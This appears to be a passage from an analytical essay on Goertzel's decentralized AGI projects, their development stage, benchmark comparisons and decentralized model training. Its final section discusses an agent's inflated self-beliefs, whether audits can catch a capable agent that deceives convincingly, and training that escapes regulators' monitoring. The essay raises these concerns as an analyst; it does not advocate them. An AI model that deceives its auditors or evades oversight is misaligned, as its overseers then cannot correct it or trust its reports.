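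One compromise is to start with a closed market and open it gradually. Tomašev and colleagues recommend beginning with narrow, controllable uses to find out which designs work. For example, agents with many different owners could translate documents or plan hospital schedules inside a sandbox. Researchers could plant a tempting but harmful shortcut and measure how many agents took it, reported it or persuaded others to use it. Repeating the trial with and without reputation scores would test whether a network's feedback produces good norms. The market could then open one channel at a time as the results improved. But nobody could force everyone in an open-source network to follow that schedule, because anyone could copy the code and open all the channels at once.

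## How far have these projects got?

Parts of the network that Goertzel and his colleagues describe are already running. But the blockchain meant to connect these parts is still a trial version, and the Hyperon agents that people can talk to rely on companies' language models for much of their intelligence.

### Running, in test or planned

The table sorts the main projects by stage as of August 2026, when Goertzel described most of them in his post on self-improving agents.

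| Project | Stage | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| SingularityNET marketplace | Running | A platform where agents can offer and call services |
| OmegaClaw | Running | Public code, and an agent named Oma that people can message on Telegram |
| Hyperon | Partly running | MeTTa and the Atomspace, which OmegaClaw uses, plus other tools not yet connected to it |
| OmegaHive, a group of OmegaClaw agents | In test | Preliminary versions |
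| ASI:Chain | In test | A public network for developers |
| ASI:Create, a workspace for building agents | In test | A closed trial |
| OmegaBuzz, a network of hives that share what they learn | Planned | A provisional name |
| BGI Labs, a new company | Being set up | Plans for commercial products based on agent hives |

Goertzel wrote that a network of hives could run on the SingularityNET platform today. He didn't say how many services the platform offers, how often customers use them or how many customers pay. Those numbers matter more than whether the platform is online. Reputation scores based on 50 jobs a day would be a poor guide to which agents to trust. If the platform handled 5 million jobs a day, researchers could check whether well-behaved agents win more work.

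OmegaClaw is the easiest part to try. Its README describes an agent that runs in a continuous loop and manages its own goals, with a core of about 200 lines of MeTTa. With so little code, most of the agent's intelligence has to come from the language model and other tools that the core calls. The agent still struggles with simple tasks. Before it discussed honesty with Goertzel, it told him it couldn't open a Google Drive link, failed to read a copy he uploaded, and only then worked out that it could open the link.

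Fetch.ai's guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* shows developers how to add two outside agents as skills, one for web search and one for technical analysis. Because a developer connects them beforehand, the setup doesn't test whether OmegaClaw could find good agents in an open market.

ASI:Chain's developer network opened in November 2025. According to the ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (2025), developers can run programs on it, help confirm transactions and collect free test tokens. Such a network can expose software faults and slow transactions. But if its tokens are worthless, cheaters can't profit and lose nothing of value when they forfeit a deposit, so developers can't use it to test whether deposits deter cheating.

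Goertzel says in the same announcement that ASI:Chain will be fast, secure and decentralized all at once, which blockchain designers have long found hard to combine. It would split into sections called shards, each with its own way of agreeing on the record, so a shard for rapid trading could use a different method from one for regions with unreliable internet. He also calls MORK, a program that runs MeTTa on a graph in a computer's main memory, "in many ways the most efficient" of its kind. He gives no measurements for either claim. Even if MORK is very fast on one machine, keeping one Atomspace up to date across continents is a harder problem, and far more demanding than the five-server trial of 2023.

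BGI Labs is supposed to expand this work and sell products in what Goertzel calls the traditional economy. He didn't name a product, a price or a customer. If BGI Labs runs its agents on its own servers and charges ordinary money, it could do very well while the decentralized network hardly grows.

### Has Hyperon taken the same tests as other AI?

Goertzel's 2026 posts about OmegaClaw report no scores on tests also used on centrally trained models, so they don't show how it compares with commercial models. In August he wrote that his team didn't yet have its own set of tests. Even a high score would mean little unless the same language model were also tested without Hyperon.

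Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, indicate the standard Hyperon has to meet. One test, ARC-AGI-3, requires an agent to work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, which treats every company's models alike. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI also reported a score of 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

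The ARC-AGI-3 result is somewhat encouraging for Goertzel. Astra's score rose to 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The software around a model can evidently make a big difference, and OmegaClaw is largely software that gives a language model a lasting memory. But OpenAI's model improved without Hyperon, so Goertzel would need to show that the Atomspace adds something that simpler kinds of memory don't.

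Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to Astra's release by saying that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that personally, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test. It compared Astra with proposed tests for AGI going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, and noted that researchers have never agreed on one. Astra had never been tested for some of the abilities they require, and for the imitation game the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

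The society isn't neutral between OpenAI and Goertzel. In a press release, the AGI Society (2026) calls him a co-founder of its conference series, lists SingularityNET's team as the contact and announces a student award called the Hyperon Prize. The critic Gary Marcus, who helped write one of the tests in the comparison, spoke at the 2026 conference. Still, the scores quoted here come from ARC Prize and OpenAI, so readers can check them without relying on the society.

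The society also warned against adding up what different systems can do. OpenAI had announced a possible solution to a famous mathematical problem about the flow of fluids, but a more capable model than Astra had produced it, so it wasn't evidence of Astra's ability. The same caution applies to networks, because a marketplace that lists an excellent translator and an excellent chess program has both abilities only if its agents can find and use the right one for a given problem.

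Goertzel's planned test suite has ten parts, including a maze, a robot garden and a simulated society. It would test his theory of cognitive synergy quite directly, by trying new mechanisms separately and together. Suppose a hive scores 40 without two new mechanisms, 45 with only the first, 47 with only the second, and 60 with both. The separate gains total 12 points but the combined gain is 20, so the extra 8 points come from the interaction between the mechanisms.

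Goertzel also wants to run deliberately bad agents through the tests to check that they score badly. For example, a hive that sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result should score worse. These are sensible precautions, but his team would be designing the tests with help from the agents being tested, so outsiders should run the tests too. Goertzel writes that one impressive demonstration wouldn't be enough. By that standard, his conversation with the agent about honesty isn't evidence of much progress toward AGI.

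### Training one model on many people's machines

A network of agents connects finished programs that may have different owners and goals, while decentralized training uses scattered machines to build a single model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train over the internet from large companies that split one run among several of their own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a company run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Splitting a run this way could make it easier to find enough electricity, but one company would still control the model.

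Slow connections are the obvious obstacle to community training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each participant trained a copy for 30 steps, then shared only the largest changes in compressed form. A full update of about 288 gigabytes would take almost 11 hours to send at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Compression made the update 146 times smaller, so the same connection could send it in under five minutes.

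Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cut their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven slices and had each machine work on one, so no machine needed to hold the whole model. Over 40 days, machines from 330 contributors took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but training continued. The run was 63 percent as efficient as training in a data center, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing capacity for the same work.

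The table compares these runs with Consilience, an earlier model trained over the internet, and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023. The compute figures are estimates based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Who could contribute machines | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compute (10²² operations) | MMLU |
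|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | Approved participants | 40 | 1,200 | 29 | 24.2% |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone with suitable hardware | 8.6 | 500 | 2.6 | – |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with suitable hardware | 72 | 1,100 | 48 | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Meta only | 70 | 2,000 | 84 | 65.6% |

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described their training run as the largest collaborative one over the internet so far. The resulting model roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B on some tests, with less training text, but did worse on several others. That is impressive for strangers training a model together over ordinary internet connections, but Meta had released LLaMA-2-70B almost three years earlier.

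The claim that anyone can join also needs some qualification. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, which rules out nearly all hobbyists. Avraham and colleagues accepted much cheaper machines, but a single gatekeeper program controlled which ones could join. Their company, Pluralis Research, also hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its progress.

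The Covenant run showed that strangers can build a model together, but it did not show that they can jointly teach it ethics. Participants supplied computing power, and a validator tested whether each participant's changes helped the model predict text. It marked down participants whose changes helped more on random text than on the text they had been given, which was a sign of copying. It didn't check what the model was learning about right and wrong. The team chose the training data and later taught the model to follow instructions in a separate stage outside the network.

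### Could this kind of training catch up?

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The internet runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B, which was still in training at the time, also falls within that range, so it too used far less compute than the leading models.

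Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in leading companies' runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up around the middle of 2031. But to stay on trend, internet training would need its largest run at the end of 2026 to use more than ten times the compute of Covenant-72B.

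Epoch AI is fairly optimistic about training over slow connections but more worried about whether anyone can gather enough machines. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could pay for a training run at today's frontier. But Bitcoin grew that large because it pays people to run the machines, and a training network would need to pay them too. Lidin and colleagues had to extend their training schedule because they had fewer participants than planned.

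Training across more groups of machines also reduces the model's quality. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolated that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a central run, and concluded that training over the internet is unlikely to catch up with centralized training this decade.

These runs only partly support Goertzel's claim that AGI won't need giant data centers. They show that the machines don't have to be in one place, but both runs still used backpropagation and a great deal of computing power. His claim depends on predictive coding and Hyperon's other methods needing much less, and neither run tested whether they do.

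### How have the predictions held up?

In October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues thought human-level AGI could plausibly arrive in three to ten years. The earliest date, October 2026, has now passed. Goertzel said in 2026 that his OmegaClaw agent was "totally not human-level AGI yet", and that there was no guarantee his new method would achieve it. The forecast could still come true by October 2033, but it will be hard to judge if nobody agrees on a test.

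BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) reported in April that a wider test network for ASI:Chain would open during 2026 and the full blockchain in late 2026 or early 2027. In August the project was still at the developer stage, and no wider test network seems to have opened since. A careful delay would be better than a rushed launch, but nobody can test the planned governance with real money and real opponents until the full blockchain opens.

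Goertzel also doesn't seem to have reported any results from the goal-deletion experiments he promised in July. In August he predicted a "striking explosion in traction and capability" over the next three to twelve months. He didn't say how many users or what test score would count as an explosion, so almost any growth could seem to confirm the prediction.

In the May press release for the AGI Society's conference, he said serious researchers understood that scaling up language models would not lead to full human-level AGI. Astra's results don't refute this, since a system can pass very hard tests and still lack important abilities. But they suggest that companies' systems were improving faster on measurable tasks than Hyperon had been shown to improve.

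### Why a capability gap matters for ethics

Safeguards that work on a weak agent may fail on a strong one. A colleague at SingularityNET caught some of the OmegaClaw agent's inflated beliefs about itself by challenging them. An agent much better at research and argument might defend the same beliefs well enough to persuade the colleague. A weak agent may also seem honest only because it can't keep up a convincing lie. Even a perfect record on today's OmegaClaw wouldn't show whether the same audits could control an agent more capable than its auditors.

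Goertzel's team could learn something about whether audits keep up with stronger models without training one. They could keep an agent's goals, memories and audits the same while connecting it to increasingly capable language models. If the audits caught less dishonesty with each stronger model while independent checks found just as much as before, the audits would be falling behind. The results would partly reflect the ethical training each company gave its model, and they wouldn't cover models stronger than those already available.

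Using the best commercial models narrows the capability gap, but it makes the network dependent on the companies it is meant to replace. A company could raise its prices, cut off access or release an update with different values. Goertzel says his team is gradually moving control of its agents from the language model to the Atomspace. That might keep the agents' goals steady through an update, but they would still lose much of their ability if the company cut off access. They could switch to a model like Covenant-72B, but that would leave them years behind the best commercial models.

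A network that falls behind would also have little influence over the leading systems. Suppose hospitals can choose between a network's care agent that always asks before sharing patients' records and a company's agent that shares them freely but catches twice as many rare illnesses. Many would choose the company's agent, and the network's ratings and votes wouldn't apply to it. Companies could copy the network's open-source safeguards, or governments could require something similar, but people outside the network would make those decisions.

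Lagging has some benefits, since weaker agents usually do less damage when they fail, and the network can learn from the leaders' mistakes. But a network too weak to influence the leading systems can still cause harm. A training network as large as Folding@home at its peak could produce a model on the scale of GPT-4 without any large data center. Epoch AI warns that regulators who rely on watching large data centers couldn't control models trained this way.
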